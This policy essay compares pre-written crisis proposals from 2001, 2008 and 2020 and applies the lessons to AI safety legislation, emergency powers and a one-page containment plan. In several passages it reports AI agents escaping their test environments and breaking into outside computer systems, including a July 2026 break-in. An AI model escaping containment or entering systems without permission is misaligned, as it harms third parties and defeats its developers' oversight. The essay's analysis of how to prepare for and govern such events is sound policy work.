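The July break-in is already a test of the second prediction, and the six-month window ends in late January 2027. The prediction will have failed if by then the government penalises a company for missing the December 31 deadline to hire outside auditors, because the government will have imposed a binding rule on the whole industry after an incident that did little lasting harm.

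## Were proposals written before past crises used when the crisis came?

In the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman argued that governments change substantially only in a crisis, real or perceived, and that "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought people like him should develop alternatives and keep them available until politicians were ready for them. Economic Sociology and Political Economy's *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023) reproduces the passage. The word "only" is too strong, since California passed its AI law in 2025 without a crisis. The rest of his remark is a prediction that can be tested, and it is close to Kingdon's. If Friedman was right, much of what governments do in a crisis should come from prepared proposals, meaning policies worked out before the event that led to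 their adoption. Five American proposals from before the crises of 2001, 2008 and 2020 give a first test.

### The homeland security agency

The U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century is usually called Hart-Rudman after its chairmen, the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman. Its first report warned in 1999 that Americans would probably die on American soil, perhaps in large numbers, as Hart reminded senators ten days after the September 11 attacks (*Testimony of Gary Hart*, 2001). Rudman told a hearing in April 2001 that the members had worked for two and a half years and, despite their varied politics, agreed unanimously on 50 recommendations (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Homeland Defense*, 2002).

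The commission's boldest proposal was a National Homeland Security Agency that would combine the Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The first three belonged to the departments of Transportation, the Treasury and Justice, whose leaders had other priorities. In March 2001 Representative Mac Thornberry introduced a 12-page bill in the U.S. House of Representatives to create the agency, the *National Homeland Security Agency Act* (2001), which listed every office to be moved. Only one colleague co-sponsored it before September. Within days of the attacks, a dozen more House members had signed on. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded* counts the commission's report among several ignored warnings.

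President Bush chose a weaker arrangement, creating a White House office on October 8, 2001 to coordinate the agencies without giving its director, Tom Ridge, control over them. Three days later, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Arlen Specter introduced a bill for a full department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2003), Ridge angered Congress by declining to testify, and the White House budget director reportedly suggested that a department might settle the matter. Bush proposed his own version in June 2002. According to Gressle's *Homeland Security Act of 2002* (2003), Congress then argued for months about the employment rights of the department's staff, and Bush signed the law on November 25.

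The law went further than the commission had proposed. The Congressional Research Service notes that Thornberry's agency would apparently have lacked Cabinet status, whereas Congress created a Cabinet department out of 22 agencies. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *National Homeland Security and Combating Terrorism Act of 2002* (2002), Lieberman had also adopted a rival commission's idea for a White House office to oversee terrorism strategy. The final law did not include that office.

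The Department of Homeland Security addressed only some of the failures that preceded the September 11 attacks. The CIA had failed to tell the FBI promptly what it knew about two of the hijackers, and both agencies stayed outside the new department.

### The Patriot Act

Attorney General John Ashcroft sent Congress a draft antiterrorism law on September 19, 2001. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks, on October 26. Justice Department lawyers could write the draft so quickly because they had wanted much of what it contained for years.

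After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration asked Congress to make it easier to use "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. Congress left the change out of its 1996 antiterrorism law, then eased the rules for criminal cases in 1998. The 2001 Patriot Act extended roving wiretaps to intelligence investigations. In 2000 the Justice Department sought clear authority to collect the addressing information on internet messages, as it already could with dialled phone numbers, but the bill died. The Patriot Act granted that authority. It also let agents search a home and tell the owner later, a power the Senate had put into a 1999 drug bill but Congress had removed before the bill became law.

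Congress did change the draft. Ashcroft wanted to hold foreigners suspected of terrorism indefinitely, but legislators required the government to charge them or begin deporting them within seven days. Legislators also set many of the surveillance powers to expire in 2005, though they made most of these permanent in 2006. The provision that best matched the failures before the attacks made it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to work together.

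### "Break the Glass"

In April 2008, a month after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and two advisers, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, showed Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke a plan for a much worse emergency. They called it "Break the Glass," after the glass over a fire alarm, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

Swagel (2009) recalls that the memo went through more than a dozen drafts. It offered four ways to shore up the banks: buying their bad mortgage assets, insuring those assets, buying stakes in the banks, or refinancing risky mortgages with a government guarantee. The advisers had in mind a $500 billion fund, against expected mortgage losses of about $250 billion at American institutions. Paulson preferred to buy the assets.

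He did not ask Congress for the money that spring, because the economy was still growing and he saw no chance of getting it. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), drawing on their time as Treasury officials, add in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* that a refusal might have set off the collapse the plan was meant to prevent.

Lehman Brothers failed on September 15. Five days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill that would have given it $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets and barred courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions. The House rejected an expanded version on September 29, and share prices fell almost 9 percent that day. On October 3 Congress passed an amended bill, which allowed court review and added an inspector general and an oversight panel. It also let the Treasury buy any other financial instrument if the secretary, after consulting Bernanke, judged the purchase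 necessary for stability.

That last clause proved crucial because Paulson soon gave up on buying assets. Banks held more than 20,000 kinds of mortgage security, and the Treasury could not have run even small test auctions before December. Jester and colleagues also calculated that a dollar invested in a bank could support $8 to $12 of lending, while a dollar spent on assets bought only a dollar's worth. On October 13, ten days after the law passed, Paulson told the heads of the nine largest banks that the government would buy stakes in them. The Treasury set aside $250 billion for banks of all sizes. Together with a government guarantee of bank debt, the investments calmed the panic, although credit markets remained strained.

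The Treasury had therefore used an idea from its memo, but not the one its secretary favoured, and staff wrote most of the terms in four days. Swagel insists the request to buy assets was sincere. He also thinks no House Republican would have voted for a bill to buy stakes in banks. If he is right, the law passed because of the memo's most popular option, although a less popular one contributed most to the rescue.

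### A regulator for mortgages and credit cards

In *Unsafe at Any Rate* (2007), Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission modelled on the Consumer Product Safety Commission. She pointed out that nobody can buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning down the house, but a family can take out a mortgage with a one-in-five chance of losing its home. Her article argued for the agency and gave a model for it, but included no legal text.

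The proposal gained supporters and detail over the next two years. John Edwards put it in his presidential campaign platform, as Democracy's *A Proposal to Protect Your Wallet* notes, and Warren and the legal scholar Oren Bar-Gill developed the argument at length in a law review. Members of Congress introduced bills in March 2009. The Obama administration soon proposed its own version, the Consumer Financial Protection Agency, which *Financial Product Safety Commission notes and sources* (2009) lists alongside those bills. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed.

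Experts had criticized the toaster comparison before Congress acted. In Porter, Draut and colleagues (2009), *Considering a Financial Product Safety Commission*, the law professor Katherine Porter objected that the Consumer Product Safety Commission mostly bans a product or allows it, whereas the same loan can help one borrower and ruin another. She preferred an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, with trials of new loans before they were sold. Congress adopted neither model. It gave the bureau power to write rules, inspect lenders and punish unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. It also put a single director in charge instead of a commission, and exempted most car dealers.

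The idea could also have come from Paulson's Treasury, which in March 2008 published a blueprint for financial regulation that included a separate agency for consumer protection and business conduct. Congress might have created a similar regulator without Warren, although campaigners and legislators took up her version.

### The pandemic playbook

In 2016, President Obama's National Security Council staff drew on the Ebola epidemic to write the 69-page *Playbook for early response to high-consequence emerging infectious disease threats*. It sets out the questions officials should ask, the agencies they should consult and the main decisions they will face.

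The Trump administration received a briefing on the pandemic playbook in 2017, and the president's homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, was enthusiastic about it, according to The Week's *The White House ignored a literal 'pandemic playbook'*. In 2018 the new national security adviser, John Bolton, removed Bossert and disbanded the office that kept the playbook. When COVID-19 came, the administration lagged behind the playbook's timetable for detecting outbreaks, securing emergency money and considering the Defense Production Act, according to a Politico investigation reported in beSpacific's *Trump team failed to follow NSC's pandemic playbook*.

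It is unclear why officials did not follow the playbook. The White House said in May 2020 that its own 2018 plans had replaced it. It is also unclear how much the playbook would have helped. It might have prompted someone to ask in January whether the country had enough tests, but it could not have supplied them.

### Why some plans were used

| Proposal | Owner in office when the crisis came | Text close to law | Needed a new law | Fit with the event | Outcome |
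|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland security agency | In Congress, not the White House | Yes | Yes | Partial | Law in 14 months, enlarged |
| Justice Department requests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Law in 45 days, with limits |
| "Break the Glass" | Yes | No | Yes | Close | Law in 18 days, different option used |
| Financial product regulator | No, until 2009 | No, until 2009 | Yes | Close | Law in 22 months, redesigned |
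| Pandemic playbook | No, not since 2018 | Not a bill | No | Close | Largely unused |

The clearest difference is whether somebody with power wanted the plan at the time. Ashcroft and Paulson had the president's support and got their laws within weeks. Thornberry had a finished bill but no support from the White House, and waited more than a year. The playbook had lost its main supporter and its office. Support can also come from an institution. In the case of the ozone treaty, governments had already agreed to work towards a protocol before scientists reported the ozone hole.

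A proposal drafted before a crisis saves time and settles details that nobody has time to debate once the crisis comes. But a detailed plan for the wrong remedy can delay the right one. If Congress had approved only the mortgage purchases that Paulson requested, the Treasury would probably have had to go back for permission to invest in banks while the panic grew. The law's broad wording avoided this, but it also gave the Treasury secretary enormous discretion, so Congress put overseers in place.

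Existing legal authority made the fastest responses possible. On September 19, 2008, four days after Lehman failed, the Treasury guaranteed money market funds without needing a vote, because it could use an emergency fund it already controlled. Many savers treat these funds like bank accounts. But having authority does not make officials act. Most of the playbook required no new law, so officials could ignore it without having to debate it in public or explain why.

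How well a proposal fits the crisis seems to affect whether it works more than whether a government adopts it. Congress created the homeland security department even though the department left out the CIA and the FBI. But in March 2020 governments dropped the detailed, official influenza plans that Macedo and Lee describe, partly because the virus was not influenza. These comparisons are suggestive at best, since only one of the five proposals went largely unused and the playbook differed from the rest in several ways.

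### Forgotten proposals and harmful ones

Prepared proposals are adopted less often than the famous successes suggest. *We Got a Vast, Unaccountable, Unconstitutional Agency* (2017), a hostile article in the Washington Free Beacon, quotes Warren's 2011 remark that few ideas from such journals become law. Congress has never fully adopted the negative income tax that Friedman's book proposed, which would have paid cash to people with low incomes. Hart-Rudman also recommended doubling federal spending on research by 2010, but the government fell short.

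Two public proposals for addressing the 2008 crisis were also discarded. In March 2008, the economist Martin Feldstein proposed that the government lend homeowners money to pay down their mortgages. Swagel's colleagues analysed the idea and found too little political support for it. The economist Luigi Zingales wanted to make banks' creditors accept shares in place of debt, but Swagel thought this was impossible to enact in time.

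Looking back from a law also makes Friedman's remark seem truer than it may be, because specialists produce so many proposals that almost any law will resemble one of them. A better test would list the proposals in circulation before a crisis, count how many of them governments adopted, and then count how many provisions of the resulting laws were new. On the second measure, the Patriot Act would support Friedman's remark, but the terms of the bank investments would not.

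Bad proposals benefit from being ready before a crisis as much as good ones do. Officials who had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein since the 1990s were also ready with their proposal when the September 11 attacks came in 2001. After the attacks, Congress let investigators search homes and notify the owners later. It passed this power as a measure against terrorism and, unlike some other powers in the same law, gave it no expiry date. In the 2013 fiscal year, investigators made about 11,000 requests to use the power or extend its use. Fewer than 1 percent concerned terrorism, and most concerned drugs. Before the attacks, Congress had removed the same power from a drug bill.

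## How should AI safety advocates prepare proposals before a crisis?

People who want stricter rules for AI can press for whatever modest law a legislature will pass now, or save stronger proposals for a crisis that might make them politically possible. A weak law might satisfy the public's demand for action and make a strong one harder to pass. But waiting leaves the danger uncontrolled, and the crisis may never come or may favour somebody else's proposal.

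### Modest laws now or strong laws later

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) defended New York's RAISE Act and argued for accepting the law on offer. The bill required developers that spent at least $100 million on training to publish safety plans and take appropriate precautions against disasters that would kill more than 100 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Critics objected that its terms were vague, that the state's attorney general had too few staff to enforce it, and that the fines might be too large for small companies and too small for large ones. Salib answered that these complaints apply to almost every law. In his view, someone should reject a bill only if they can describe a better one and have reason to think legislators will offer it.

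Salib correctly predicted that Congress would pass no safety law soon, and New York later enacted a version of RAISE. But he also expected no other federal action on AI safety, and a year later the White House forced two models off the market. State laws could not have prevented this improvised response, because they gave federal officials no powers.

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026) warned of the opposite mistake, which is proposing a law that is too weak. He feared that a leaked draft law Anthropic had shown to members of Congress could close the policy window and prevent stronger rules while the risks kept growing.

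A rough calculation shows how large that effect would have to be to justify waiting. Suppose a strong law would do five times as much good as a modest one, and that without a modest law there is a 40 percent chance that a crisis will produce the strong one. If the modest law does 1 unit of good, the expected value of waiting is 0.4 × 5 = 2. If advocates accept the modest law and the chance of the strong one falls to q, the expected value is 5q + (1 − q), because the modest law stays in force if the strong one fails. The two options are equal when q is 25 percent, so accepting the modest law is better unless it cuts the chance of the strong law from 40 percent to below 25 percent. The calculation leaves out any good the modest law does before the crisis, which would further favor accepting it.

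A modest law does not always prevent a stricter one. Congress passed a drug law in 1938 and a stricter one in 1962. A modest law does more damage if it cancels other protections. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, would have overridden the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that version, calls this a bold bet because the federal replacement might not survive review. Advocates can reasonably accept a weak law that leaves states and later Congresses free to go further, and oppose one that does not.

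### Building capacity first

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Bullock propose that governments prepare to regulate AI without imposing heavy rules yet. They assume that AI might bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within about ten years, that nobody knows how or when, and that competent agencies take a long time to build. They reject leaving safety to the market because companies under competitive pressure spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders. They also reject strict precaution because it starts from uncertainty about the risks and so gives little guidance on what to regulate.

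Winter and Bullock want reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models before release, and secure channels for sharing information with allies. They also want voluntary security standards for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Under their proposal, officials could update legal definitions faster than Congress can amend a statute. Winter and Bullock say the burden on companies would be negligible and taxpayers would bear most of the cost.

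Winter and Bullock's argument about lead times is strong, and events in June 2026 support it. Officials had export controls, a small testing office and little in between, so they used the export controls. Winter and Bullock are less convincing when they claim that if the stakes are this high, almost anything that slightly improves the odds is worth its downsides. The same reasoning could justify the moratoriums they reject, whose supporters also think they improve the odds.

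The plan also depends on the capacity surviving until the government needs it. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by the blogger gabsherm, reports that the Trump administration revoked the federal order on AI safety, narrowed the mission of the AI Safety Institute, and dissolved a review board for major cyberattacks in the middle of an investigation. A new president can remove capacity that rests on an executive order, so advocates have good reason to want it established by statute with its own budget.

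Other advocates want strict rules at once. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked for safety standards that the government sets and enforces. They wanted mandatory independent audits and no weakening of state laws, and argued that the summer's incidents had shown the limits of voluntary promises. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, the Democratic senator Adam Schiff (2026) compared the delay in regulating AI to Congress's failure to regulate social media.

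Winter and Bullock's objection to precaution is weaker when a failure has already happened. Before 2026, a law on containing AI agents would have rested partly on guesswork about how they might escape. Now that several companies' agents have broken into outside systems during tests, legislators know what they want to prevent. The objection still applies to dangers nobody has observed, such as new kinds of deception by more capable systems. Advocates can therefore ask for binding rules on containment now, build the capacity to detect other dangers, and draft stronger powers for later. These requests conflict only if a legislator offers one in exchange for dropping another.

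### What a prepared proposal contains

A crisis proposal has to first specify the event that would trigger it. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for corporate risk managers, warns that recent emergency proposals assume somebody will recognise an imminent catastrophe but don't state what evidence would be enough. If the trigger is vague, officials can do nothing out of caution or too much out of fear.

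An American law on reporting cyberattacks shows how an undefined trigger can cause delay. In March 2020, a federal commission published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity. Nine months later, the public learned that hackers had broken into government agencies through SolarWinds software. Congress drew heavily on the recommendations when it passed the reporting law in 2022, according to gabsherm, so preparing the proposals early worked. But the law left officials to define which attacks companies must report, and four years later they still had not done so, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

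The proposal should then state the power it requests and keep that power as narrow as the event allows. If officials can withdraw a product but can't take a smaller step, such as pausing one kind of test, they may hesitate or withdraw the product needlessly. A good proposal therefore offers several steps, with a low threshold for the mildest and higher thresholds for more severe ones.

The legal authority officials use determines how fast they can act and often what form the action takes. The June order was based on nationality only because officials relied on export law. Settling the authority beforehand also keeps a temporary practice from becoming the rule. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation, argues that when the administration cleared GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it formalised government approval before release, a practice Congress had never voted on.

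Writing the text of a proposal before a crisis saves weeks and makes advocates settle definitions while they have time. Publishing the draft early lets other people find the mistakes. When Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced FRONTIER in July, Representative Scott Peters said in a statement released by Obernolte's office that comments from researchers and civil society groups on an earlier draft had produced a better bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill also dropped the earlier draft's protections for whistleblowers across the industry. FRONTIER invited the public to report incidents but did not protect employees who did so.

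The proposal also needs an organization to run it, with staff who could start the week a crisis begins. Without trained evaluators, an official with emergency powers would have to rely on the company's claims and its competitors' complaints. A cost estimate guards against overcorrection because critics can check before the crisis whether the measure would break even. Governments closed schools for months in 2020 without such an estimate.

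Finally, a proposal should include limits. An emergency order should expire within weeks unless officials make a new finding, because officials who fear blame would otherwise keep it in place. Standing rules, such as reporting requirements, should instead have a fixed review date, with an independent study due beforehand. A sunset clause could end them just when the public has lost interest, and so recreate the original neglect. Numerical thresholds should be adjustable in both directions, as the limits in the ozone treaty are.

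### Three bills

All three bills before Congress in early December 2026 would put their new regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act came from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan leads the revised FRONTIER Act. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | SAFE AI | MONITOR | FRONTIER |
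|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Release of a new model | Must meet government standards, and Commerce can block it | Needs a licence | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models |
| Limits on the pace of AI development | Yes | No | No |
| Stronger state laws | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed since the revision |

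SAFE AI is the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which would close the gap that the July break-in exposed. The proposal would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders, so a company in Hugging Face's position could seek compensation without waiting for a regulator. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

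The main weakness of SAFE AI is its timetable. The commerce secretary would almost immediately gain the power to halt a model, but most other measures would begin eighteen months after the law passed. If Congress passed it in early 2027, they would start in the second half of 2028. Until then, the secretary could halt a model without having evaluators inside the company to judge whether it was dangerous. Officials were in a similar position on June 12, 2026. Having this power without the evaluators makes an overcorrection more likely.

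The European Union had to postpone rules for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards were not ready, and an American law could have the same problem without SAFE AI's eighteen-month wait. But only some of SAFE AI's measures depend on standards. A company can report an incident, preserve its records and admit a government evaluator before anyone has defined a safe model. Congress could start those duties within sixty days and keep the eighteen months for the standards. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text, so advocates could propose this change.

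FRONTIER is the least demanding of the bills but contains the most detailed public account of emergency powers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version defined an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending danger that a model would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The danger had to come from the model helping with weapons, committing serious crimes without real human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

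Under that version, a provisional order against a model would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem before an order was issued, unless the danger was too urgent. It could also demand a hearing where the secretary had to justify the order, and then go to court.

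If these rules had applied to the June order, the 45-day limit would have changed nothing, because the government lifted the order after eighteen days. Giving Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first might have changed a great deal, since it trained a filter against the reported technique. Officials would also have had to explain in a written finding why Fable was more dangerous than weaker models that found the same flaws. Under the July version, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency power, which would probably have ruled out export controls for that purpose. This protects companies from improvised orders but leaves the government unable to act if Congress has defined the risk badly.

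The July version had a flaw in its revisable thresholds. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it let the regulator raise that threshold but apparently not lower it. Raising it would spare companies whose once-exceptional models had become ordinary. But if developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

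The revised FRONTIER Act also adds civil penalties for near misses, according to Bureau of AI. Near misses are worth recording because they provide evidence without anyone being harmed, but penalizing the near miss itself would give companies a reason not to notice it. In American aviation, pilots can avoid a penalty for many kinds of unintentional mistakes by reporting them promptly, and a similar rule for AI would probably yield more reports.

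### Runbooks, staff and crisis protocols

Some people in AI policy recommend preparing a "February 2020" checklist, named after the month when a few people could see COVID-19 coming and most institutions had no plan. The idea is that AI could suddenly become the country's most important issue, leaving officials no time to study it. An organisation writes a runbook, an ordered list of specific tasks, for each of the one to three crises it thinks most likely, and updates these about twice a year.

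Advocates can find gaps in their preparation by checking what each task in the runbook requires. If a task for the first morning is to call a committee's chief counsel, somebody must already know that person. If another is to send out draft text, a lawyer must already have checked it. The runbook has to name the person who decides to start it, because staff who fear looking foolish will tend to wait too long. It also needs an owner, which the American pandemic playbook lacked by 2020. Rehearsal helps too, and Bureau of AI advises companies to follow a discussion exercise with a live drill of their shutdown procedures.

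Personal relationships decide whether anyone reads the proposal. Gabsherm argues that members of Congress take cues from people they already trust, often their own staff, before they listen to outside experts. Staff should see the proposal before the crisis, and it should be short enough to start a negotiation. Gabsherm also counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists, so advocates cannot match the industry's access, but they can find a few people inside government who want the proposal for their own reasons. Such allies matter more than general goodwill, since the laws gabsherm cites all grew out of relationships within government.

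Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reports that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19. When an incident occurs, they plan to quickly bring together developers, independent experts and officials to brief legislators. Advocates could suggest people for these briefings now. They will also have a good opportunity to improve the bills when sponsors reintroduce them in the new Congress.

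Some incidents will need several governments to act together. According to gabsherm, a March 2026 report from the British research institute Chatham House argues that governments can act decisively in a crisis only if they have effective policies in place beforehand. For countries acting together, this means a protocol that states which incidents to report, whom to call, how soon, and what information to share. The protocol could include a method for tracing an attack, so that officials do not have to devise one during a dispute over who was responsible. Governments could agree to most of this without agreeing on how to regulate AI, as they did with nuclear accidents in 1986.

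Preparing a protocol is easier than getting rivals to use it. China or the United States might hide an escape to avoid revealing what its models can do. Allies could adopt it first and invite others later, but it would initially miss some of the incidents most likely to raise international tension.

### A one-page plan for an escaped AI agent

The plan below illustrates how the parts fit together. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, would run it in response to an event like the July break-in.

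| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI system under test enters a computer outside the developer's control without permission |
| Decision-maker | The head of CAISI, or a named deputy |
| First day | The developer stops the test, cuts its network connection, saves all logs, and tells the victim and CAISI. CAISI has every company running similar tests search its own logs within 24 hours |
| First week | Independent investigators examine the logs. Commerce may pause that type of test at the company and must list what the company has to fix. CAISI publishes the confirmed facts |
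| First month | Investigators publish their findings. CAISI issues an interim rule on isolating such tests, and Congress considers the same text as an amendment to an existing bill |
| Legal authority | Voluntary agreements at first; a short statute for the pause and the rule |
| Cost | About $50 million a year for the industry |
| Limits | A pause ends after 14 days unless Commerce makes a new finding, and after 45 days in any case. The interim rule expires after a year, with a review at six months |

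Most reporting deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, and that discovery may take days, as it did in July. The plan addresses this weakness by requiring other companies to search their logs. CAISI would order the search as soon as a victim reported an attack that looked like the work of AI agents, even if no developer had come forward. By comparison, California's SB 53 gives developers fifteen days to report most serious incidents.

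The event in the first row does not require deaths or a minimum amount of damage, because even a single break-in that does little harm is a reason to investigate. The measures are mild enough to justify so low a threshold. Withdrawing a model from the public is a severe step that would need evidence that customers could cause serious harm with it, which an escape during internal testing does not provide.

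The cost is a guess, as it would be in most such plans. It assumes that ten developers each spend $5 million a year to isolate their tests and pay outsiders to check them, or $50 million in total. At that cost, the rule would break even if it cut the yearly chance of a cyberattack that did $10 billion of damage from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The estimate leaves out one drawback, that tests cut off from the internet may reveal less about how models behave there. The interim rule could therefore let developers test on a realistic copy of the internet.

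The plan needs a statute because existing authority is weak. CAISI can ask for logs under its agreements with companies, but a company could refuse. The July version of the FRONTIER Act included an emergency power that covered internal development, but officials would have had to predict 50 serious casualties or $1 billion in damage to use it. The July break-in might not have met that test. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models about a month after the break-in. If the text had already been written, he could have proposed it within days.

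On the first day, advocates would send the page to the staff who already knew it and avoid guessing publicly about the cause. During the week, they would offer experts to the House caucus and explain why the proposed powers were limited. By the end of the month, they would have compared the plan with the investigators' findings and dropped any parts that did not fit.

### What could go wrong

Advocates may prepare for the wrong crisis. A containment plan would be useless if criminals used a freely downloadable model to attack thousands of businesses, because no developer or official could withdraw or pause it. Detailed influenza plans had a similar problem in 2020. The best protection is to work mostly on things that many crises would require, such as a reporting channel, evaluators with security clearances and contacts in other countries. A separate plan for a downloadable hacking model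 would have to focus on defence, including emergency help for hospitals and small businesses with no security staff. It might also explain why a ban on all open models, a likely demand after such an attack, would not remove the copies already in circulation.

If advocates treat every jailbreak as the start of a catastrophe, officials will stop answering their calls. Publishing the criteria for raising an alarm beforehand helps, especially if they include what would not count. For example, a technique that works equally well on weaker models already on sale would not justify an emergency. This rule would have been a reason for restraint in June. But an organisation that waits for certainty may start its runbook after the important meetings have ended. Advocates can reduce that risk by starting private tasks early, such as checking facts and calling experts, while keeping a higher threshold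 for public alarm.

Using a disaster to pass a law that advocates already wanted may look like exploiting the victims, and that objection is fair when the law has little to do with the disaster, as with the search power in the Patriot Act. Advocates should be able to say which provisions would have prevented or limited the event, and put the rest in a separate bill. This test may sometimes exclude a useful reform, such as the 1962 requirement to prove that drugs work, but legislators can still adopt such a reform openly on its merits. Publishing proposals before anyone has died also makes it harder to accuse advocates of opportunism.

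Companies may shape the proposals that would govern them. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Companies could have paid their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the result. Hashim objected that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

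The numbers in the draft were almost the same as FRONTIER's, and both resemble California's. What a threshold controls matters more than its exact value. A threshold is defensible as a trigger for an emergency shutdown, but if it is the only ground on which the government may ever block a model, it could prevent officials from acting on smaller or slower dangers. OpenAI's blueprint raises a related problem, since Khan found that its evaluators could not block a release and that developers could go ahead if a review ran late, which would give a company a reason to slow the review down.

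Excluding companies would be a mistake, because they know most about how their systems fail. It would be safer to take their technical advice in public but not let them choose the people who evaluate them. Advocates could copy a safeguard from the July version of FRONTIER, which required Congress's audit agency to report annually on whether evaluators remained independent of the industry. A stronger safeguard would have companies pay into a common fund, which the regulator would use to pay evaluators it assigned, so that no evaluator depended on pleasing the company it inspected.
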